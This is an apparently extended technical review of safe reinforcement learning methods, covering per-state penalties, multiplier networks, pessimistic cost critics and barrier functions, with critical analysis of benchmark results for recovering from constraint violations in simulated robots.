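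*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* describes this pattern as typical of a single weight, which makes the policy too cautious in safe regions and leaves it unsafe in hazardous ones. But the per-state hinge does no better in this example. It doesn't penalise the first state, and its slope of 4 is too small for the second, so neither cost changes and the average stays above the limit. A slope of 6 would bring the second state's cost down to 10. The slope of a per-state penalty has to exceed the exchange rate between reward and cost in every unsafe state, and that rate can be much higher than the optimal multiplier λ* for the average.

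### When the per-state penalty is too strict

If the designer cares about an average, such as the average latency of a cellular network, a per-state penalty sacrifices reward unnecessarily. The same happens when some states have unavoidably high costs. If no policy could bring the second state's cost below 12, costs of 4 and 12 would comfortably satisfy the average limit, but the per-state penalty would still push the policy to lower the second cost.

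Discounting makes the per-state version even stricter. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 15 in a hazard 100 steps after the start. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted cost is about 5.5 from the start, which is within a limit of 10, but 15 from the state just before the hazard, which exceeds it. CSAC-LB draws its states from stored experience, which includes states in the middle of an episode, so it penalises this policy even though the original constraint allows it.

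Some methods limit the cost of the worst single step instead of the total cost from each state. *MDPO* (2026) shows that this guarantees the cumulative limit is met if the single-step limit is at most 1 − γ times the cumulative one. With γ = 0.99 and a cumulative limit of 10, the expected cost of a run's worst step can be at most 0.1. If touching a hazard costs 1 per step, the robot may then touch one in at most a tenth of its runs, whereas the cumulative limit alone would let it touch several in every run.

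### A separate multiplier for each state

The exchange rate between reward and cost differs between states, so a Lagrangian method learns a separate multiplier for each state. Because a continuous state space has infinitely many states, Ma and colleagues train a network that takes a state as input and outputs its multiplier.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* gives two reasons why representing the multipliers with a network worsens the usual oscillation. The network generalises between similar states, so a high multiplier in a hazard spreads to safe states nearby. The agent also visits different states as the policy changes, and further training can erase the multipliers of hazards it no longer visits. As a remedy, the paper computes a target for each sampled state, max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)), where F(s) measures the state's violation and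 ρ is the weight of a quadratic penalty. It then trains the network to match these targets by ordinary regression.

CSAC-LB needs no such network because its slope depends only on the current cost estimate in each state. This avoids forgetting, but the slope's maximum, μ, is the same in every state.

### Underestimated costs

A learner can measure average cost by running whole episodes and adding up the costs. It cannot measure every state's cost this way, because in a continuous environment it rarely visits the same state twice. Per-state penalties therefore rely on the cost critic to estimate both the size of the violation and the direction that lowers it. If the critic estimates the cost of the second state at 9 instead of 14, an exterior penalty there is zero because the estimate is within the limit.

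Critics tend to underestimate cost. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic's error for each is independently +2 or −2 with equal probability. The errors average zero, but a policy that picks the action with the lower estimate will choose one rated 8 three-quarters of the time, so the average estimate for its choice is 9. The critic also trains on its own estimates of later states, so the error spreads to earlier ones.

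Underestimated costs also affect methods that penalise average cost, particularly when the average itself comes from a critic. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares the critics' estimates in CPO and the PID Lagrangian method with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy, and finds consistent underestimation across environments. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) runs a similar check on SAC-Lagrangian with 100 episodes, and finds severe underestimation together with poor compliance with the cost limit.

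Wu and colleagues point out that larger errors are acceptable in a reward critic than in a cost critic. A reward estimate is useful as long as it ranks the actions correctly, but the learner compares a cost estimate with a fixed limit, and a small error can put the estimate on the wrong side of that limit. With a per-state penalty, the learner makes this comparison separately in every sampled state.

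### Pessimistic cost critics

The journal version of CSAC-LB (Zhang and colleagues) trains two cost critics and uses the larger estimate. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the larger estimate is on average about 0.56σ higher than a single one, or 1.1 higher when σ = 2. If the critics on average estimate a state's cost at 9 when it is actually 11, the larger estimate would average about 10.1, just enough to trigger the penalty.

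The correction raises the estimated cost even of safe states where the critics are unbiased. A state with a true cost of 9 would also appear to have a cost of 10.1, and the learner would give up reward to lower a cost that was already acceptable.

Wu and colleagues use a more general version of this idea. They train several cost critics and take the mean of the estimates plus k times their standard deviation. With two critics and k = 1, this equals the larger estimate. They acknowledge that raising the estimates shrinks the set of policies that count as acceptable, which may exclude the best one. Their algorithm, CAL, adds an augmented Lagrangian to keep the policy from oscillating. The agent then gathers more data around one good policy, so the critics' estimates there move closer together and the extra margin shrinks.

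That remedy requires fresh data. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the same kind of estimate for offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed dataset, but is limited to a narrower set of policies.

Disagreement between critics is also an imperfect sign of error. The critics that Wu and colleagues use differ only in their initial weights and learn from the same data. If those data contain few violations in some region, every critic may be wrong in the same way, and taking the largest estimate changes little.

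Two other methods offer finer control over the bias. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) train each critic to predict the distribution of future cost as a set of quantiles. They pool the quantiles from all critics and drop the lowest few. The more they drop, the more cautious the estimate.

MICE, Gao and colleagues' algorithm, raises the cost estimates mainly near past violations. It stores unsafe states from recent experience and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. This extra cost rises when the critic has been underestimating and falls when it has been overestimating. Overestimating cost discourages exploration. That is useful near a hazard but harmful elsewhere, so it makes sense to raise the estimates selectively. But resemblance is a rough guide to danger, because a safe path beside a hazard looks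 much like the hazard. Multiplier networks have the same difficulty.

### When violation is no longer avoidable

Ma and colleagues give the example of emergency braking in a car that can decelerate at up to 5 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car needs 40 metres to stop. Whether it hits an obstacle 60 metres ahead depends on the policy, but it will hit one 30 metres ahead under any policy.

No per-state penalty can make that second state safe. The state's multiplier grows without bound, as a single multiplier does when no policy is feasible, and Ma and colleagues treat a very large value as a sign that the state cannot be made safe. The slope of a smoothed barrier is capped at μ, so such states cannot dominate the update in the same way.

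If the cost depended on impact speed, full braking from 30 metres would still be better, because it lowers that speed to 10 m/s. If every collision has the same cost, the agent can only learn to avoid reaching that state.

CSAC-LB learns this through its cost critic, whose estimates for earlier states include discounted future collisions. At 60 metres, the critic estimates a low cost for braking and a high one for accelerating, so the penalty pushes the policy towards braking. This works only if the cost limit is low enough. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is 10, the penalty never becomes active. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.1, it can act up to 229 steps before a collision that is certain to happen.

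### Viability, entropy and the size of the penalty

In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) study how a learner comes to avoid such states. They call a state viable if some policy can avoid failure from there forever, and unviable if failure is inevitable. They combine a penalty for failure with entropy regularisation, which rewards varied actions, as in soft actor-critic.

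The entropy bonus affects safety. If a policy takes only safe actions, its entropy in a state is at most the logarithm of the number of safe actions there. In a grid world with four possible moves, the maximum is 1.39 in open space and 1.10 beside a cliff, where only three moves are safe. The bonus therefore favours policies that stay away from the edge. The temperature parameter sets the weight of entropy relative to reward.

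Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty makes the most likely action in every viable state a safe one. The entropy bonus gives every action some probability, so the policy as a whole is never perfectly safe, but raising the penalty can make unsafe actions as rare as the designer likes. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions and a deterministic environment.

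The required penalty depends on how long the agent can survive after failure has become inevitable. If the penalty comes only at failure, discounting shrinks it at every step of this delay, so the required size grows exponentially with the longest possible delay. With γ = 0.99, a delay of 100 steps multiplies it by 2.7 and a delay of 500 steps by about 150. Penalising these unviable states before failure reduces the problem, but the learner then needs some way to recognise them. The penalty must also rise with the temperature, because a strong enough entropy bonus outweighs any fixed penalty. CSAC-LB is built on soft actor-critic, so it has the same conflict between entropy and penalty, and the slope of its penalty is fixed.

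In one experiment, a pendulum started upright and earned reward for leaning towards 40 degrees, an angle from which its motor was too weak to recover. The trained policies leaned towards the target but stopped short of it, and those trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright. Massiani and colleagues then added random noise to the actions, up to half the motor's maximum torque. Policies trained at a temperature of 0.1 avoided failure in 16% of episodes, compared with practically all episodes at 0.4.

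The results for a one-legged hopping robot were less consistent. With noise of up to half the maximum action, success rose from 31% at a temperature of 0.1 to 95% at 0.9, then fell to 83% at 1.0. Results varied widely between training runs, and at high temperatures some robots learned to stand still. Both experiments ended an episode at the first failure, so they provide evidence about avoiding danger but not about recovering from it.

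### Control barrier functions

Control theory has a more direct way to act on individual states. A control barrier function h(x) is positive inside a safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The controller may choose only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive constant α. Inside the safe set, this limits how fast the system can approach the boundary. Outside it, h is negative and the right-hand side is positive, so h has to rise. If h = −2 and α = 0.5 per second, h must increase by at least 1 per second at first, and after two seconds it is no lower than about −0.74. Mestres and colleagues' safe gradient flow imposes a similar condition on the policy's parameters instead of the system's state.

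Returning to safety requires an accurate model of how actions affect h, and an available action that satisfies the condition at every point along the way. For the car at 30 metres, a natural choice of h is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, which gives −10. Full braking keeps h at −10 and gentler braking lowers it, so no action satisfies the condition. With some other choices of h, full braking would satisfy the condition until the collision, because the condition only requires h to rise towards zero, not to reach it before the car hits the obstacle. Ma and colleagues consider the need for a model the main drawback of this family of methods.

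The condition restricts actions but does not itself provide a gradient for learning. A typical safety filter changes the policy's proposed action as little as possible to satisfy the condition. The machine then behaves more safely, but the policy's parameters stay the same, so without the filter the policy would propose the same unsafe action again.

Training can take the filter into account if the learner can differentiate through it. *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) merges several constraints into one smooth barrier function, which gives the filter's solution as an explicit formula. In simulation, training with this formula took much less computation than differentiating through a numerical solver. The policy then learns how its proposed actions affect reward after the filter has corrected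 them, so it may never learn to propose safe actions itself.

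## How recovery is measured, and which methods recover in simulation

Researchers have tested many of these methods on Safety-Gymnasium, a shared set of simulated tasks introduced by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023). According to *SafeDreamer*, the library uses the physics simulator MuJoCo and builds on Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning algorithms and environments.

The two main kinds of task are locomotion and navigation. In locomotion, a robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost for going too fast. The robots include the four-legged Ant, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Humanoid. In navigation, a simple robot called Point or Car has to reach a goal or a button while avoiding hazardous areas, which it detects with simulated lidar. The robot earns reward for approaching the goal and loses reward for moving away, so its total reward can be negative.

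Training on the locomotion tasks probably starts within the cost limit, since a robot that can barely walk won't break a speed limit, and crosses it later as the robot learns to run. Belouadah and colleagues expect the violations on these tasks to be sudden and large.

The most common cost limit is 25 per episode. Hazra and colleagues use navigation episodes of 1,000 steps, so if each step in a hazard adds 1 to the cost, the robot can spend up to 2.5% of its time in hazards without exceeding the limit. Because chance affects training, researchers repeat each run with several random seeds, usually five or six in the comparisons below.

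### What final averages hide

Papers usually report a method's mean return, which is the total reward per episode, and its mean cost near the end of training. Neither average shows how the policy changed during training. A learner whose cost alternates between 4 and 44 has an average cost of 24 and meets a limit of 25, even though half of its policies violate the constraint.

Belouadah and colleagues calculate their scores from the last 100 of 500 epochs, each 20,000 steps long, so a violation in the first 400 epochs has no direct effect on the score. They also use the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results. If five runs end with costs of 20, 22, 24, 26 and 200, the ordinary mean is 58.4 but the interquartile mean is 24. Dropping extremes is sensible when comparing returns, because it stops one odd run from dominating the comparison, but the odd run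 may matter most when assessing safety.

To measure recovery directly, Belouadah and colleagues define three further metrics:

- **Violation frequency** is the fraction of epochs in which the average cost exceeds the limit, counted after the first 30% of training.
- **Time to safety** is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the policy is back within the limit.
- **Reward preservation** is the return after recovery divided by the return before it.

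These metrics improve on final averages, but each leaves something out. Violation frequency excludes the first 150 epochs, when a policy that started outside the limit would have to recover.

Time to safety does not account for the size of the violation. A method that removes 2 units of excess cost in 4 epochs scores better than one that removes 60 units in 10 epochs, although the second reduces cost 12 times as fast. A violation can also end by chance. If a policy sits exactly at the limit and its measured cost is equally likely to be above or below it in each epoch, violations last two epochs on average, even without any correction.

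Reward preservation can penalise a method for losing reward that it had to lose to satisfy the constraint. In the running example, where the reward is 3θ and the excess cost is θ, returning from θ = 1 to the limit reduces the reward from 3 to 0, so reward preservation is 0 for every method. In the published results, CSPO's reward preservation is within 1% of 1 on seven of nine tasks. Either most of the violations were too small to affect the return much, or the robots' growing skill made up for the loss. The ratio is unreliable when returns are close to zero. On CarButton, where CSPO's final return was 0.70, it averaged 1.005 with a standard deviation of 0.347.

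### Twelve methods with a limit of 25

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on five locomotion and four navigation tasks, using five seeds and a limit of 25. The other methods were IPO, P3O, EPO, APPO, PPO-Lagrangian, CPPO-PID (PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier), CPO, projection-based CPO, C-TRPO, FOCOPS and CUP. FOCOPS calculates improved action probabilities and then trains the policy network to match them. CUP improves reward first and then projects the policy back towards the constraint. Both FOCOPS and CUP also adapt a multiplier.

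On PointGoal, CSPO earned a return of 23.79 at a cost of 23.7. IPO came close with 23.35, but its cost was 27.5, and CPO earned 22.58 at a cost of 26.9. The table gives return and cost for seven of the methods on four tasks:

| Method | PointGoal | Humanoid | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 23.8 / 23.7 | 6,497 / 18.0 | 1,692 / 7.1 | 2,008 / 15.5 |
| APPO | 23.1 / 24.3 | 6,093 / 25.3 | 1,230 / 23.6 | 1,771 / 23.1 |
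| PPO-Lagrangian | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,841 / 24.6 |
| CPPO-PID | 6.4 / 25.1 | 6,417 / 26.4 | 1,579 / 21.4 | 2,798 / 24.2 |
| C-TRPO | 19.3 / 24.8 | 5,451 / 15.9 | 1,597 / 23.2 | 2,749 / 15.3 |
| EPO | 20.2 / 24.6 | 5,746 / 13.1 | 1,340 / 12.1 | 2,102 / 10.9 |
| IPO | 23.4 / 27.5 | 6,270 / 30.4 | 186 / 27.1 | 1,826 / 23.8 |

Of these seven methods, only CSPO ended within the limit on all nine tasks, but it did not always earn the most reward. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS (2,871), CPPO-PID, C-TRPO and EPO all earned more while staying within the limit. The conference poster by Belouadah and colleagues leaves HalfCheetah, Swimmer and CarGoal out of its summary. It also gives 1,559 as the best baseline return on Hopper, although their paper lists 1,597 for C-TRPO, at a cost within the limit.

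IPO's mean cost exceeded the limit on eight of the nine tasks, by between 0.6 and 9.7. An undefined logarithm is unlikely to be the cause, because OmniSafe's version keeps a positive weight on cost above the limit. A learner with no cost signal would also tend to exceed the limit by much more as it gained reward. It seems more likely that the weight is too small or responds too late.

Among the exterior penalties, P3O ended within the limit on Hopper, with a cost of 24.4 and a return of 1,255, about a quarter below CSPO's return. EPO's costs were lower, at 11 to 19 on the five locomotion tasks. One would expect this from the smooth version of its penalty, which keeps lowering cost after the policy becomes safe.

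Recovery steps that ignore reward did not guarantee a safe final policy either. CPO ended above the limit on PointGoal, CarGoal, CarButton and Hopper, and C-TRPO did so on CarGoal, CarButton and PointButton. Even if a cost-only step works, the policy can still end in violation if the next reward step takes it back over the limit.

### How much the rankings can bear

Many of the gaps between the best methods are small compared with their uncertainty. On PointGoal, the 95% confidence interval for CSPO's return runs from 23.0 to 24.5, and APPO's from 22.8 to 23.5. The differences are clearer on Humanoid, where CSPO does better than CPO, and on HalfCheetah, where it does worse than FOCOPS. The intervals are rough because they come from only five seeds.

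The ranking of methods also depends on how strictly the cost limit is applied. Belouadah and colleagues single out the best return among methods whose mean cost is within the limit of 25, so a method with a cost of 25.1 does not qualify. This rule disadvantages adaptive multipliers, which are designed to settle exactly at the limit, because noise can push their mean cost over it. On Humanoid, PPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 6,415, more than any baseline that qualified, but it did not qualify because its cost was 25.5 ± 0.7.

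Tuning may explain some of the larger differences. CPPO-PID did well on HalfCheetah but scored only 6.4 on PointGoal, where the simpler PPO-Lagrangian scored 21.8. Stooke and colleagues tuned the controller's constants by hand for their own tests, where it performed much better. The settings published with the CSPO results do not include separate proportional and derivative constants, so it is hard to tell how well the controller was tuned for these tasks.

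Fixed penalties have a similar problem. The published settings list one penalty factor for P3O and one for IPO, even though returns range from below 1 on CarButton to over 6,000 on Humanoid. CSPO used one value of its correction strength α for locomotion and another for navigation. Setting α automatically gave costs comparable to those from a well-chosen fixed value, but rewards were not consistently better.

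### How long violations lasted

The recovery results show a more consistent advantage for CSPO. This table gives the average time to safety in epochs for the six methods that Belouadah and colleagues include in their detailed recovery results:

| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPPO-PID | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 21.5 | 9.3 |
| PointButton | 3.7 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 12.2 |
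| CarGoal | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 39.5 | 9.9 |
| CarButton | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11.8 | 12.3 | 11.4 | 10.4 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 4.6 | 14.0 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 21.4 |
| Humanoid | 4.9 | 4.2 | 9.7 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 3.2 | 26.3 | 9.3 | 35.7 | 30.5 |
| Hopper | 2.3 | 3.0 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 14.1 | 23.7 |
| Swimmer | 4.4 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 12.8 | 77.5 | 38.5 |

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on every task, from 1.4 times as fast on PointButton to almost nine times as fast on Hopper. APPO recovered faster than CSPO on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. Both CSPO and APPO add a quadratic penalty to the multiplier, and they were the two fastest methods on eight of the nine tasks. This is good evidence that responding immediately to violations shortens them, as augmented Lagrangian theory predicts.

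The comparison with APPO is weaker evidence for CSPO's distinctive feature, dividing the correction by the squared length of the cost gradient. Belouadah and colleagues argue that the comparison isolates this feature because CSPO without it resembles APPO. But the division also changes the overall strength of the correction. CSPO might have outperformed APPO on some tasks because its correction was stronger on average, in which case a larger penalty factor would have helped APPO just as much. A fairer test would first match the average strength of the two corrections.

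All six methods in the table use multipliers. The table has no recovery times for IPO, P3O, EPO, CPO, projection-based CPO or C-TRPO, so it doesn't show whether barriers, fixed penalties or cost-only steps recover faster than an adaptive multiplier.

Shorter violations did not always mean less total time in violation. The results include a "number of violations" for each method, which appears to count epochs above the limit. If it counted separate violations, FOCOPS would have spent about 4,600 epochs above the limit on PointGoal, but training lasted only 500. On Ant, the count is 122.6 for CSPO and 122.0 for PPO-Lagrangian. Dividing by the average violation length gives roughly 24 separate violations for CSPO and 9 for PPO-Lagrangian. CSPO returned to safety almost three times as fast but crossed the limit more often, so both methods spent about the same time above it.

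On PointGoal, CSPO reduced the total number of epochs in violation from about 112 to 66. On Humanoid, CUP spent only 36 epochs in violation, compared with 101 for CSPO, but took longer to recover each time. A designer who cares about total exposure to danger might prefer CUP on Humanoid, while one who needs every violation to be brief might prefer CSPO.

Some differences in time to safety are also close to the resolution of the measurement. If the recorded cost is OmniSafe's running average, it can stay above the limit for an epoch or two after the policy has recovered. That lag could account for a one-epoch gap between CSPO and APPO, but it is much less likely to account for the 18-epoch gap between CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian on Hopper.

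### Recovery in flat and steep regions

To explain the tasks where APPO was faster, Belouadah and colleagues sorted CSPO's violations by the length of the cost gradient. They called the lowest 30% flat and the highest 30% steep:

| Task | Time to safety, flat | Time to safety, steep | Reward preservation, flat | Reward preservation, steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3.63 | 5.25 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
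| Humanoid | 2.33 | 6.17 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 4.19 | 7.45 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

CSPO took longer to recover in steep regions than in flat ones on all three tasks, and more than twice as long on Humanoid. Its authors attribute this to deliberate caution, meant to prevent overshooting and preserve reward. Yet CSPO preserved slightly less reward in steep regions than in flat ones. The slow recoveries may still have preserved more reward than fast ones would have in the same regions, but showing this would require testing a stronger correction there.

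Another, less favorable explanation is that a step towards reward can raise cost more where the cost is steep, which could slow recovery by offsetting more of the correction. The violations in steep regions may also have been larger to begin with.

Changing one setting at a time gives cleaner evidence about the correction. On PointGoal, a larger α brought the cost back within the limit faster but temporarily lowered reward, as expected from the method's design. CSPO was also less sensitive than PPO-Lagrangian to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. Starting values from 0.001 to 0.05 led to similar final results, but 0.1 made CSPO too cautious and lowered its return.

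### Proactive CPO with looser limits

Yang and colleagues tested the smoothed barrier in Proactive CPO on four speed-limited robots with six seeds. They set each limit at half the cost of an agent that TRPO, the algorithm underlying CPO, had trained without a constraint. The limit for Ant was therefore 465, compared with 25 in the CSPO tests. The table gives return and cost for four of their seven methods:

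| Task and limit | Proactive CPO | IPO | APPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 250 | 1,342 / 239 | 1,096 / 247 | 1,150 / 249 | 1,307 / 259 |
| Walker, 333 | 3,572 / 313 | 3,138 / 344 | 2,798 / 336 | 2,785 / 295 |
| Ant, 465 | 3,752 / 449 | 3,966 / 505 | 3,469 / 460 | 3,444 / 467 |
| HalfCheetah, 450 | 3,747 / 432 | 3,835 / 476 | 3,373 / 449 | 3,303 / 515 |

On all four tasks, Proactive CPO earned the highest return among the methods that stayed within the cost limit. IPO earned more on Ant and HalfCheetah but exceeded the limit on both, as well as on Walker. On Ant, IPO earned 214 more units of return than Proactive CPO and incurred 56 more units of cost. The two methods may have found different points on the same trade-off between reward and cost, in which case Proactive CPO's policy was safer but no more capable.

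Proactive CPO's final costs were about 3% to 6% below the limits, as expected from a barrier that acts before a violation. In a separate test of four values of the barrier's sharpness μ, larger values led to higher returns and higher costs. This also fits the theory, because a sharper barrier lets the policy settle closer to the limit.

The costs of TRPO-Lagrangian varied much more between runs, with a confidence interval of ±294 on HalfCheetah compared with ±16 for Proactive CPO. APPO, which doesn't use a barrier, had an interval of ±4 on the same task, so a barrier isn't necessary for this kind of consistency.

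The comparison with IPO comes closest to testing the straight-line extension of the barrier, but Proactive CPO also adds an exploration bonus and takes fixed-length trust-region steps, while IPO uses PPO. Yang and colleagues support the preemptive penalty partly by comparing Proactive CPO with TRPO-Lagrangian, which lacks both the barrier and the bonus. They test the bonus and the barrier separately in an appendix.

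These tests are more about avoiding violations than recovering from them. In two further tasks, where a robot moves in a circle inside a boundary, Yang and colleagues report that Proactive CPO's cost stayed below the limit throughout training, so those runs give no information about recovery. In an earlier preprint, which did not include IPO and APPO as baselines, they also refer to an assumption that the initial policy is feasible.

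### IP3O and the choice of α

Hazra and colleagues compared IP3O, which rewards keeping a margin below the limit, with IPO, P3O, CPO, projection-based CPO, FOCOPS, CUP, PPO-Lagrangian, CPPO-PID and ordinary PPO. They used a limit of 25 and a penalty weight of 20, and trained for 2.5 million steps (500 epochs of 5,000), a quarter as many as in the CSPO tests.

The tests covered three groups of tasks, each with its own value of α, the parameter that sets how far the incentive reaches inside the limit:

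| Tasks | α | Reported result for IP3O |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-limited locomotion | 0.5 | within the limit, with better returns than other compliant methods |
| Navigation to goals and buttons | 0.1 | higher rewards but frequent violations |
| Bullet Safety Gym (circling, reaching and gathering) | 1.0 | best compliance overall, slightly lower reward |

Hazra and colleagues present their results as graphs, which makes small differences hard to judge. They report that IP3O had the lowest violations in the locomotion and Bullet task groups and was slightly behind the best method in navigation.

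IP3O was safest where α was largest and broke the limit most often where α was smallest, so the three groups differ partly because the designers asked for different levels of safety. In a test on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, raising α above 0.5 did not improve compliance much. A designer using IP3O on a new task would therefore have to search for a suitable α, and some policies trained during that search would probably be unsafe.

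Hazra and colleagues attribute the lower returns of IPO and P3O on locomotion tasks to a sharp change in gradient near the limit. That is plausible for P3O, whose penalty slope jumps from zero to 20 there. But IP3O also has a slope of 20 at the limit and beyond, so a policy well outside the limit gets the same penalty gradient from both methods. Any advantage of IP3O in these tests must come from its behavior inside the limit or just around it.

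They also tested a multi-agent version in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with ten cars at an intersection or in a parking lot. It earned about as much reward as multi-agent versions of PPO and P3O. The tests measured total reward, and safety counted mainly as a means to earn it, so the results are weak evidence about recovery.

### When the same baseline gets different results

The developers of the winning method ran each of these three comparisons. The results may still be correct, but developers know their own method best and usually have more reason to tune it than its rivals.

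The baseline results show how much the setup can matter. Hazra and colleagues report that FOCOPS and projection-based CPO earned higher returns than IP3O on Ant and HalfCheetah but had difficulty finding a feasible policy. In the CSPO tests, FOCOPS had the highest return on HalfCheetah of the methods within the cost limit of 25, with a cost of 20.3. Projection-based CPO ended on Ant with a cost of 18.5 and a return of only 1,729, against more than 3,000 for CPO and IPO. Both teams used the same limit and based their baselines on OmniSafe's code. The amount of training and the settings differed, and that may have been enough to make the same method appear unsafe in one set of tests and safe, or even overly cautious, in the other.

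The CSPO and IP3O papers both found that IPO often violated the limit in navigation, but their evidence is not fully independent because both used the same library's version of IPO. They may have reproduced a weakness in that library's code or default settings, and the algorithm that Liu and colleagues described could behave differently.

### Why a violation in training is not a controlled test

In these comparisons, each method trains its own policy and recovers from its own violations. A method that prevents large violations has smaller ones to correct, which shortens its time to safety even if its correction is no stronger. Time to safety therefore reflects both prevention and recovery. This may be acceptable when choosing a training method, but it can't show which method would best repair a given unsafe policy.

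Recovery time also depends on the multiplier's history. In the running example with step sizes of 0.1, a learner that starts at θ = 1 needs 29 updates to return to the limit if its multiplier starts at zero. If earlier violations have already raised the multiplier to 3, the learner needs only 16 updates and never moves further past the limit. Violation frequency is counted only after the multiplier has had 150 epochs to adapt, so recovery from a saved unsafe policy with a fresh multiplier could be considerably slower than the published times suggest. A smoothed barrier with a fixed μ would have the same penalty slope at a given violation in both situations, because it doesn't depend on earlier violations.

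## Off-policy tests of the smoothed barrier, on a robot and beyond control tasks

The methods in the CSPO, Proactive CPO and IP3O comparisons collect fresh data for every update. Off-policy methods instead reuse stored experience, much of which earlier versions of the policy collected. CSAC-LB combines a smoothed barrier with this kind of learning. In the 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues trained it on one navigation task and two walking tasks, with five random seeds each. They compared it with three other methods based on soft actor-critic (SAC):

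- SAC with a fixed penalty of 30 for violations.
- SAC-Lagrangian, which learns one multiplier for all states.
- WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), which extends SAC-Lagrangian by limiting the average of the worst outcomes. Zhang and colleagues used a setting of 0.5, which means the worst half.

All four methods used the same network size, learning rate and batch size. CSAC-LB had μ = 2, so its penalty slope never exceeded 2. The published settings do not include a cost limit.

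| Method | PointGoal | Walking at 0.375 m/s | Walking at 0.9 m/s | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAC-LB | learns the task | walks | gallops | walks |
| SAC, fixed penalty | stays at the start | reasonable policy | accelerates and falls | fails |
| SAC-Lagrangian | learns, then declines | stands still | stands still | fails |
| WCSAC | stays at the start | reasonable policy | some runs stop early | fails |

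### Why the multiplier fell on PointGoal

In PointGoal1, an agent moves across a plane to a goal. At each step it receives a binary cost that shows whether it has hit an obstacle. Training lasted 3 million steps. CSAC-LB and SAC-Lagrangian both learned to reach the goal. The other two methods caused fewer violations, but only because their agents stayed where they started.

SAC-Lagrangian's performance declined later in training, while CSAC-LB's did not. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to violations being rare. Most stored steps were safe, so the Lagrange multiplier fell, in many runs almost to zero, and the learner risked ignoring the constraint.

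Suppose, for example, that 95 of every 100 runs have no cost and the other five each have a cost of 60. The average cost is 3. If the limit is 5, the multiplier falls, even though one run in twenty has 12 times the permitted cost.

The multiplier works as designed here, because the policy satisfies the average constraint. A problem arises when the agent finds a way to earn more reward at a higher cost, because the multiplier then has to build up again from almost zero.

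Stored experience can lengthen this delay. If most of the stored states used to set SAC-Lagrangian's multiplier come from a period when the agent avoided obstacles, the average predicted cost may stay low even after the agent starts hitting them.

The explanation also depends on the missing cost limit. Costs in this task are never negative, so for the average predicted cost to fall below the limit, either the limit must have been above zero or the critic must have wrongly predicted negative costs.

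CSAC-LB has no multiplier that can decay. Its penalty responds to violations immediately, and separately in each state. That is a more likely advantage than the one Zhang and colleagues claim, that the log barrier lets the agent explore the safe boundary effectively, because the preprint's penalty is zero up to the limit.

CSAC-LB's signal can still be weak when violations are rare. Each update uses a batch of 256 stored steps. If the predicted cost exceeds the limit in 0.5% of all stored steps, about 28% of batches contain no such step, and the penalty has no effect on those updates. The cost critic also has few examples of violations to learn from.

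Another remedy is to update the multiplier based on bad outcomes. In the example above, the average over the worst half of the runs is 6, so a multiplier updated from that average would rise while the ordinary one fell. WCSAC uses this kind of measure, but on PointGoal it produced an agent that didn't move, so greater sensitivity to bad outcomes also has risks.

A multiplier can also grow too large. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests SAC-Lagrangian on CartPole, where a controller moves a cart to balance a pole and must keep the cart within a permitted range. On the balancing task, SAC-Lagrangian earned a return of 34.0 ± 33.4, while SAC without a constraint earned 88.5 ± 0.6. The paper attributes the low and variable return to the multiplier, which oscillated and penalised the policy too heavily before settling.

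SAC-Lagrangian lost that reward because of how it learned, not because of the constraint. The paper's own method, which uses a model of the cart to correct unsafe actions, earned 88.6 ± 0.3 with no violations, so safe behaviour on this task required giving up almost no reward. A fixed penalty had the opposite problem on a second task, in which the cart had to follow a target. It still left 18.3% of steps unsafe, down from 35.0%.

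### Holding a walking speed

The walking tasks use a simulated Unitree A1, a dog-sized four-legged robot. The policy receives 78 measurements and sets target positions for 12 joints. The robot has to stay within 20% of a target speed of 0.375 or 0.9 m/s while using as little energy as possible. Training lasted 1 million steps for each speed.

CSAC-LB was the only method that learned both tasks. At the lower speed its robot walked, lifting one leg after another, and at the higher speed it galloped. Zhang and colleagues report that WCSAC and SAC with a fixed penalty also learned reasonable policies at the lower speed, although they write in the caption to their learning curves that SAC only learned to fall over.

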